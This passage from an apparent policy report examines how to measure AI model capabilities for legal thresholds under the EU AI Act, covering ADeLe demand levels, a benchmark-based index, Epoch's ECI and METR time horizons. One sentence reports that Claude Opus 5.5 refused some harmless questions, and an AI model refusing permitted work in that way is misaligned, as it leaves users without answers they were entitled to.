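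Even when the general factor is strong, models with the same general score can differ in ways that matter. Suppose scores on a planning test have a standard deviation of 20 points and the general factor explains 80% of their variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of about 9 points (20 × √0.2). If it follows a bell curve, two models with the same general score will differ by more than 10 points on planning about 43% of the time. A difference of that size hardly affects a ranking of models from weakest to strongest, but it could decide which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

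A small component can also matter in practice. Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability drove how well models performed as agents, although the programming component explained only a small share of the differences between models on ordinary benchmarks. A regulator who kept only the largest component would lose some of the information most relevant to autonomous systems.

It also matters why the scores go together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that are good at many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because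 Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

If the correlations between abilities are deep, a single score would be hard to game, since a developer couldn't hold down the tested abilities without weakening the rest. If the correlations are contingent, a developer could put less effort into the abilities the law tests and more into everything else. The law would then weaken the correlations that had justified a single score. The newest models in these studies also date from 2025. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, which could make models' abilities more uneven.

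The best compromise is probably to test a few groups of capabilities, chosen by how the law would use the results. Ilić and Gignac's knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more with each other and at 0.90 or more with the reading tests, so a regulator could merge knowledge and reading and lose little information. Planning and acting without help should have a separate group even if their scores usually follow the general factor, because a model that is unusually good at them may need different precautions, such as limits on the tools it can use.

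### Specialised models

All the studies above examined language models, most of them built for general use. The correlations they found may not hold for a biological design tool, a model that learns from protein or DNA sequences and proposes new ones. Many such tools can't read a question in English, so they would fail every test of comprehension or reasoning however well they design proteins. AlphaGo similarly played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

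Adding specialised models to a sample can change the groups as well as the scores. Ruan and colleagues included several models trained specifically on code, which may be one reason programming appeared as a separate component. Biological design might also appear as one if the sample included enough biological design tools and there were tests that could be run on them.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) warns that a general capability measure is only as general as the models and benchmarks it is based on, and that coding tests would not help to assess biological capabilities. Before testing, Burden and colleagues exclude any model that can't take instructions for a variety of tasks. That is reasonable for deciding which models are general-purpose. But a law against catastrophic misuse that used the same groups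 would leave out a biological design tool however good it became at designing toxins, so the law would need a separate test for such tools.

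## Measuring a model's level in each group

Once a regulator has chosen the capability groups, testers have to give each model a level in each one. Burden and colleagues reject simply averaging a model's scores on benchmarks for the group, because an average depends on the questions as much as on the model.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a model can correctly answer 40% of the questions on a test without guessing, and it guesses at random on the rest. With the same ability, it will score about 55% if each question has four options, about 46% if each has ten, and about 40% if it has to write its own answers.

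Tests also differ in difficulty, and comparing each score with a baseline doesn't fully correct for this. A gain of ten points over a baseline of 90% removes every remaining error, while the same gain over a baseline of 30% removes only one error in seven.

An average also gives little idea of what a model will do next. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known American school mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

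Many benchmarks don't measure exactly what their names suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also depended heavily on several other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate a good model from a slightly better one. Test designers can also make a question harder by bundling several problems into it, even if each problem is as easy as before. A model that gets a simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

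### The Annotated Demand Levels procedure

Zhou and colleagues' alternative is called Annotated Demand Levels, or ADeLe. Testers using it rate the questions before they rate any model.

Each question is rated on 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. A puzzle about which of several overlapping classes contain others might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. A question about where a girl will look for her marble after someone has moved it without her knowledge might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

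People would take far too long to do this for thousands of questions, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The five researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. This is encouraging, but all five co-wrote the paper, and a regulator would want people with no stake in the method to do the same check.

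Testers next discard questions that a model might fail for lack of an ability other than the one being measured. To measure knowledge of natural science at level 3, they drop every question with any other demand above 3. Otherwise a model that knew the physics could fail because of the algebra. For natural science, this leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions. These still have other demands, since hardly any question calls for only one ability.

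Testers then plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability, θ in the standard psychometric formula, is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

The same model answered 62% of those natural science questions correctly. If testers added 500 copies of every level 5 question, its average would fall below 40%. But its success rate at level 5 would not change, and its ability would still be 4.3.

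A model's level also depends only on its own answers, unlike the results of factor analysis or the EU's test for high-impact capabilities, both of which depend on other models. With an ADeLe threshold, a developer would at least know what level to compare its model with.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the demand ratings predict success on individual questions. Their measure was the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Across 15 models the average was 0.84 for questions like those the predictor had learned from, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The method is therefore less accurate on unfamiliar questions, where a regulator most needs its predictions. A predictor based on the words in the questions fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe routinely reaches 0.85 or more,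 but it did so for only five of the 15 models, even on familiar kinds of question. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

The first version of ADeLe has gaps that matter for a legal category. It covers only text, has no rubric for planning, and has only about 300 questions that test social understanding. It also has very few questions above level 5, the last level its rubrics describe. Some of o1's abilities were estimated at above 5, but these values depend partly on the curve's assumption that success falls to zero by level 20. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so the best ones today would probably be above 5 in most abilities. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a second rubric that would divide the hardest questions into levels from 5 to 10+. Until someone builds it and finds enough questions, ADeLe is better suited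 to a low threshold than to one for the most advanced models.

### What the levels mean

Zhou and colleagues based the five levels for knowledge roughly on elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They then used the share of people who could answer a question to make level 4 in one ability comparable to level 4 in another.

Their work and the later study by Burden and colleagues contain three versions of this rule. In the first, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l. In the second, at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people include somebody who can answer it, so about three people in 10^l can. In the third, used by Burden and colleagues, one person in 10^l can. Depending on the version, a level 4 question is one that one person in 1,000, about 3,300, or 10,000 can answer. A law that specified only "level 4" would leave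 a tenfold uncertainty about how hard the questions should be.

All three are rules of thumb, because GPT-4o assigned the levels from written descriptions without any data on how people had done. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend human norming, which means giving the questions to people and resetting the levels according to how many succeed. If a share p of people answer correctly, the level becomes

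L = −log₁₀(p)

so a question that one person in ten can answer is level 1, and one that one person in 1,000 can answer is level 3.

The lower levels would be fairly cheap to norm. Burden and colleagues estimate that a few hundred questions per domain would be enough, each answered by dozens of people recruited online. The upper levels would be harder to norm because so few people succeed at them. At level 5, only one person in 100,000 does, so even if 100,000 people tried a question, there would be a 37% chance that none of them got it right.

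Burden and colleagues suggest some ways around this. Researchers could fit a curve to the results for moderately hard questions and extend it to harder ones. They could also use a language model to pick out the hardest questions, then give only those to experts, although this would show only that somebody can answer a question, not how rare such people are. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses existing results from human tests and has a language model estimate how the whole world's population would have done. Each of these methods relies on estimates rather than measurements at the top of the scale, where a threshold for frontier models would be.

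### Fifteen models and three thresholds

Burden and colleagues tried the method on the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. This is the lower of the EU's two categories, so their thresholds don't apply to systemic risk. They took the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had tested and averaged each model's abilities in the four domains they had chosen. They used the original ADeLe levels, since nobody had yet normed them.

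| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest threshold met (3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
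| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | None |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | None |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | None |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | None |

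A threshold of 3.5 admits eight models, 4.0 admits four, and 4.5 admits only o1. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to the authorities, but they describe 4.0 as a level that fits regulators' expectations of competence. They say it also seems to capture the models people intuitively think of as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o scored 3.90 in their results, so a threshold of 4.0 excludes it while admitting a distilled model with 14 billion parameters that scored 4.13.

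GPT-4o answered slightly more of the 16,108 questions correctly, 71.3% against 69.8%. It probably scored lower on the four domains because none of them measures knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step gain most in logic and mathematics. The test conditions may also have contributed, since the distilled model could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and GPT-4o 2,000. A threshold of 3.75 would have admitted GPT-4o and still excluded Llama-3.1-405B, but choosing it for that reason would mean adjusting the test to fit a conclusion already reached.

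A threshold of 4.0 is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), should count as significantly general. Eleven of the 15 models have published sizes. All eleven have at least a billion parameters, but only two of them reach 4.0. Either the recital is far too broad or the threshold is too strict for this purpose, and a regulator who adopted the threshold would have to explain the discrepancy.

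The choice of mean made little difference. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A weak domain lowers both of these more than it lowers the arithmetic mean, and it lowers the harmonic mean most. But these models scored fairly evenly across the domains, so no model's three means differed by more than 0.14, and all three means give the same result at thresholds of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest using the arithmetic mean, which is the simplest.

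Models with uneven scores would be harder to classify. A model that scores 5.0, 5.0, 4.6 and 2.4 has an arithmetic mean of 4.25, a geometric mean of 4.08 and a harmonic mean of 3.87, so only the harmonic mean puts it below a threshold of 4.0.

A law could instead apply a threshold to each domain separately. If a model had to reach 4.0 in all four, the uneven model would fail, but if three of four were enough, it would pass. Burden and colleagues suggest three of four as a possible rule because even the best models have an occasional blind spot. This rule can also be stricter than an average. A model with scores of 5.1, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.9 has an arithmetic mean of 4.2 but passes in only one domain. The law would also have to define a domain. Two of the four have two parts each, and when Burden and colleagues varied the number of passes required, they counted six abilities instead of four domains.

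### What counts as competent

The AI Act requires a general-purpose model to perform tasks "competently", and under ADeLe a model has reached a level when it succeeds half the time on tasks at that level. Psychologists have long used the 50% point because it is convenient for locating an ability on a scale. It is an odd standard of competence, since being competent at a task usually means succeeding much more than half the time.

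Two models with the same ability can also differ in reliability. Suppose both have an ability of 4.0, but as tasks get harder, the success rate falls gradually for the first (a = 1 in the psychometric formula) and steeply for the second (a = 3). The first succeeds at least 90% of the time only up to level 1.8, and the second up to level 3.3. A regulator could read this 90% level off the same curve without further testing and publish it beside the ability.

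Even a 90% level is an average over many questions, and doesn't show whether a model will get the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 models. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four, and those in the same family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model tried every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

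The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, which required consistency, they averaged 86%. When one correct answer out of 16 was enough, all five scored 100%. Small differences between models on a single try were large on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, although about four of those points came from Claude's refusals to answer harmless questions.

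If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of families would have had no errors. The actual figure was much higher because errors were concentrated in certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating the test would therefore reveal some of the unreliability, but a regulator would also need to vary the questions.

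The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on one try, and nobody tested whether the same person would get all 16 right.

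The right standard depends on what the category is for. An attacker who can check each result and try again needs a model to succeed only once, so a category meant to prevent misuse should be based on the best of many attempts. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans needs it to be right nearly every time. For the EU's general-purpose category, a success rate well above half seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "competently" than either extreme.

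Competence could also mean doing better than people, but this requires choosing which people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Many published baselines are much less thorough. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the human average would have been lower than that if one participant had scored 18 points less.

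How difficult a task is for people may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was one of the easiest tasks for people but one of the models' worst. Selecting questions that models had failed may exaggerate this contrast, and ADeLe reduces the problem by measuring each ability separately. But if difficulty for people and models also differs in this way within an ability, a model's success will not fall steadily as the human-normed level rises, and the 50% point will mean little.

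A question's level depends on the population used to set it. If one in 100 adults with a secondary education can answer a question, but only one in 1,000 people worldwide can, the question is level 2 for the first population and level 3 for the second. The same model could therefore be above or below a legal threshold depending on which population the regulator used.

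## Combining the scores and setting a threshold

ADeLe gives a model a separate level for each ability. A regulator can instead combine scores on several benchmarks into one number and compare it with a threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose this for identifying high-impact capabilities under the EU AI Act. The Act defines these capabilities relative to other models, so the method only has to compare models and doesn't have to explain what each level of ability means.

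The proposed basket contains six public benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro:** multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each
- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
- **MATH-level-5:** the hardest of five levels of competition mathematics
- **HumanEval:** short programming problems
- **SWE-Bench-verified:** 50 of its 500 software repair tasks, which the model does as an agent
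- **MLE-Bench:** a reduced set of machine-learning engineering tasks, also for agents

A benchmark should be widely accepted and take no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work to run. It should also leave models room to improve, so the regulator would drop it once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum. The study's worked example covers 33 models as of February 2025 but uses only the first four benchmarks, so it doesn't test how well a model works as an agent.

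### How four scores become one

Principal component analysis replaces several scores with fewer numbers while keeping as much as possible of the differences between models. With two tests, each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with one score measured across and the other upwards. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's score on it is how far along that direction its dot lies. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining differences, such as a model being unusually good at one of the tests. With four tests, the graph would need four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

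Scores vary more on some tests than on others, and the tests with more variation would dominate the combined result. To prevent this, Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardise each score by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, GPT-4o got 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, where the average was 39.3% and the standard deviation was 15.3 points, so its standardised score is 0.30.

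The first component gives the four standardised scores almost equal weight, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. It explains 69% of the variance, and the next two components explain 18% and 6%. The study treats the first as a measure of general capability and ignores the others, so a model's particular strengths and weaknesses affect its classification only through the total.

A developer doesn't need to repeat the analysis to score a new model. With each test result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

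Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

where P is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 makes the average score of the 33 models zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its scores were the least spread out, so one point on it makes more difference to a model's relative position. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

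The study also offers a plain average of the test results as a simpler alternative. On the same data, this average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o, so the more complicated formula doesn't change which models fall into the category in this example.

### A close call

The regulator chooses a reference model, and that model's score is the threshold. The example uses GPT-4o, whose score is 0.99. The next model down is Mistral Large, at 0.94.

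| Test | Weight | GPT-4o result | Weight × result | Mistral Large result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | | **0.93** |

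Both totals are slightly lower than the study's own scores because the published weights are rounded. A developer who used the published formula would find that GPT-4o misses the threshold that its own score defines, so an official formula would need weights with more decimal places.

The study's unrounded scores are 0.993 and 0.942, a gap of 0.051. To close it on GPQA-diamond alone, Mistral Large would need to gain 0.051 / 3.27 = 0.0156, or about 1.6 percentage points. That is 3.1 of the test's 198 questions, so Mistral Large would need four more correct answers to enter the category.

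A different set of 198 equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.419 × 0.581 / 198) = 0.035

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Mistral Large's result is therefore uncertain by about 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.6 points that decide its classification. Both models answered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out when comparing them. But their results would have to correlate at about 0.9 across questions for the standard error of the difference to fall to 1.6 points.

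### How DeepSeek-R1 came 31st

DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the sample, came 31st of 33 with a score of −2.66. It scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, although random guessing among four options would give about 25%. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. The formula counts unfinished answers as wrong.

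Other results in the sample look wrong too. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, came 32nd with 1.5% on GPQA-diamond, despite solving 80.5% of the HumanEval problems. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The study filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates, which may explain some of the odd results. The odd results also helped determine the averages and weights, so they affected the scores of all the other models.

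The study describes the example as a proof of concept with many known failures, and a real assessment would be more careful. But the study's proposed settings for these tests specify that models should reason before answering, without worked examples, and how many times to run each test, without setting a limit on the length of answers. A regulator would have to set a generous limit and have testers report how many answers were unfinished. Otherwise, a model that ran out of tokens on a tenth of the questions would just look slightly weaker, which is harder to notice than a result far below chance.

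The same mistake would have ended R1's assessment early under the study's tiered procedure, which saves developers from running every test on weak models:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. The developer runs the remaining tests, including the expensive agent tasks, and calculates the overall score.

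The percentages are only illustrations, but they work well on the 33 models. Nineteen would need only one test, and eleven pass all three cut-offs, including all nine that reach the final threshold. R1's MMLU-Pro score was 49.9%, so its developer would have stopped at the first step without running the tests that made the error obvious.

The cut-offs also change what the category measures. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on the other two tests would score 2.44 by the formula alone, far above the threshold, but the tiered procedure would exclude it for missing the first cut-off by one point. The second step is also unclear about whether missing one cut-off is enough to exclude a model, or whether it must miss both. Llama 3.1 405B, with 35.9% and 45.2%, missed one and narrowly passed the other.

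### Where compute gives a different answer

Llama 3.1 405B is also a good example of how a capability index and a compute threshold can disagree. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, this comes to

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the Llama model's total. A threshold of 10^25 operations therefore covers the Llama model and leaves out DeepSeek-V3. The index does the opposite, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and Llama 0.52.

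Epoch AI publishes another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many more benchmarks. Its scores for five of the models, based on September 2026 data, are a useful check. The GPT-4o score is for the August 2024 version.

| Model | Score in the study's example | Category with GPT-4o as reference | Epoch AI's index (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | In | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |
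| GPT-4o | 0.99 | In | 129.1 (124.1–130.7) |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | Out | 128.8 (124.4–130.8) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | Out | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | Out | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |

DeepSeek-V3 scores above Llama on both indices, which supports the case against relying on compute. But GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama are barely distinguishable on the ECI, so a threshold that includes GPT-4o and excludes the other two reflects the choice of four tests as much as any difference in capability. R1, however, scores more than ten points above GPT-4o on the ECI.

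### Stable rankings and stable categories

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how far the ranking changed when they added random noise to the results, removed benchmarks or removed models. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. With 33 models there are 528 pairs.

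| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Noise of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Noise of 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
| Removing one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Removing two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Removing 20 models at random | 0.98 on average |
| Removing 30 models at random | 0.81 on average |

The study gives two values for noise of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining the difference. It concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though it calls the tests preliminary.

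The results are good evidence that the index separates strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that a category based on it would be stable. A tau of 0.97 means that only 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order, though most pairs were so far apart that they were unlikely to. A threshold always falls between two models that are next to each other in the ranking, and such pairs are the most likely to change order.

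Noise of 2.5 points on each test typically moves a model's overall score by about 0.13, two and a half times the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. If the threshold stayed at 0.993, Mistral Large would cross it about 35% of the time. Noise of 2.5 points is less than the standard error of one run of GPQA-diamond, although the study calls even its smallest noise level a big disturbance.

Removing HumanEval disturbed the ranking less than removing any other single test. But on the remaining three tests, with either the same weights or equal ones, Mistral Large scores higher than GPT-4o and enters the category. The study suggests that HumanEval may already have been too easy for the best models by May 2025, so the regulator would soon have had to remove it.

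A regulator could get a more stable category by putting the threshold in a wide gap between scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.78 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 1.34. With a threshold halfway between them, the same noise would move each model across it only about 4% of the time. But the gap might not last, because new models could fill it within months. The gap is also unrelated to how dangerous the models on either side are.

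A stable ranking can also be wrong. R1's score was too low for a reason that affected all four tests, so it would stay near the bottom however much random noise the researchers added. Checks of this kind can show whether a ranking depends on luck, but they can't detect a consistent mistake in the testing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The study's method needs a result for every model on every test, or an estimate to fill the gap. This becomes a problem when developers stop running old tests that have become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the ECI, which was developed to connect benchmarks that were run on different models. Its dataset had 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

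The method applies the standard psychometric S-curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model's expected score depends on its capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark and models B and C on another, B's scores link the two benchmarks, so A can be compared with C.

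Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep curve, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. ARC-AGI is therefore better for distinguishing models in that range, but less informative about models far above or below it.

The ECI has no maximum, so it can stay useful for longer than a fixed set of tests. It also comes with 90% intervals, which a regulator could use to decide how sure to be before including a model. But several of its features that are harmless in research would cause problems in a law.

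Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that an ECI value means nothing by itself. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and it may revisit those reference points. It also calculates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when other models or tests enter the data. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold without anyone changing or retesting it. A law that used the ECI would have to specify a fixed version of the data and the calculation, or define the threshold as the score of a named model.

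The choice of benchmarks also affects the combined score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their own collection probably gives too much weight to areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Google DeepMind funded their work and employed two of the authors. A regulator would probably want to choose the tests itself if the result decided Google DeepMind's legal duties, though these ties are no reason to distrust the research.

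Perfect results are another difficulty, because on an S-curve no finite capability gives an expected result of exactly 100%. Epoch AI therefore replaces 100% with 99.9% before the calculation. Tim H points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the choice of replacement affects the index. On ARC-AGI alone, a result of 99% would imply an ECI of about 167, and 99.9% would imply about 178. The effect on the final score should be much smaller, because the complete calculation also uses the model's other results. But it would be largest for models that do almost perfectly on many tests, which are the models a frontier law is mostly concerned with.

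### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a unit that legislators can understand, which is the time people take to do a task. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

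The measurements for individual models are very uncertain. According to Understanding AI, METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. If a law covered models with a time horizon above 16 hours, the test would not show whether it applied to Opus 4.6.

The times for people are uncertain too. METR normally treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed attempts, tasks that nobody completed and small numbers of attempts. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference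 between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours might then have a true horizon of about 4 hours or 23 hours.

The time horizon is therefore much better for tracking the speed of progress than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. That decision may be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

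### A duty tied to an index value

No law yet uses such an index. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, proposes that AI companies commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach an ECI of 205, and more after that. Governments could press companies to agree.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The post argues for 205 by comparing the worst nuclear disaster, which caused about $700 billion in damage, with the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. At the time of the hack, the strongest public model had an ECI of 169. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five ECI points, as the time horizon once did.

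These assumptions lead to a threshold of about 205. The nuclear disaster was between 117 and 233 times as costly as the hack, which is about seven or eight doublings. At five points per doubling, the danger would reach that level at an ECI of 203 to 208. If danger doubled only every ten points, the threshold would be 238 to 248. There is no evidence for either rate, and ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

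The timing is also a problem. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, models would reach 205 in about mid-2029. The post cites a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210, which models would reach only four months later. Companies would need to start well before 205 to have the safety work ready in time.

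A specific number is still easier to act on than a promise to do more when models become dangerous. Companies could plan for it, and outsiders could see whether they kept their word. Any other number would have the same advantages, though, so they are not a reason to choose 205.

### Where to put the line

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the authorities to set the threshold on legal, policy and risk grounds. Their own reference model, GPT-4o, was an arbitrary choice, and they suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If they had used o1-preview, which scored 2.79, the category would have contained two of the 33 models instead of nine. The ranking would have been the same, and there is no statistical reason to prefer either GPT-4o or o1-preview as the reference.

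The study's method assumes that the regulator already knows which models count as the most advanced, and it would put the threshold between the weakest of those and the strongest of the rest. The Act doesn't specify how many models that includes, and any choice soon becomes outdated as models improve. By mid-August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out with an ECI of 150, about 40 later models had scored higher. The study proposes an update every six months, but the regulator would have to decide each time how many models to include.

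A regulator that wants to limit harm needs other information. Suppose that wrongly exempting a dangerous model would be nine times as costly as wrongly including a harmless one. Including a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

The regulator could set the threshold at the index value where the chance that a model is dangerous reaches 10%, if it knew that value. It would have to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be and find out how often models with a given score turn out to be dangerous, neither of which benchmark results can show.

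The regulator could also make classification depend less on a few questions by treating models within 0.26 of the GPT-4o threshold as borderline. This margin is twice the effect of the smallest noise in the study, and five of the 33 models would fall within it, including GPT-4o itself. The regulator could require more testing for those five and classify the other 28 immediately.

More questions of the same kind would make the scores of borderline models more precise, but they wouldn't show which models could help someone attack a power grid. To find that out, the regulator would have to test for that skill.

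## Building categories on dangerous capabilities

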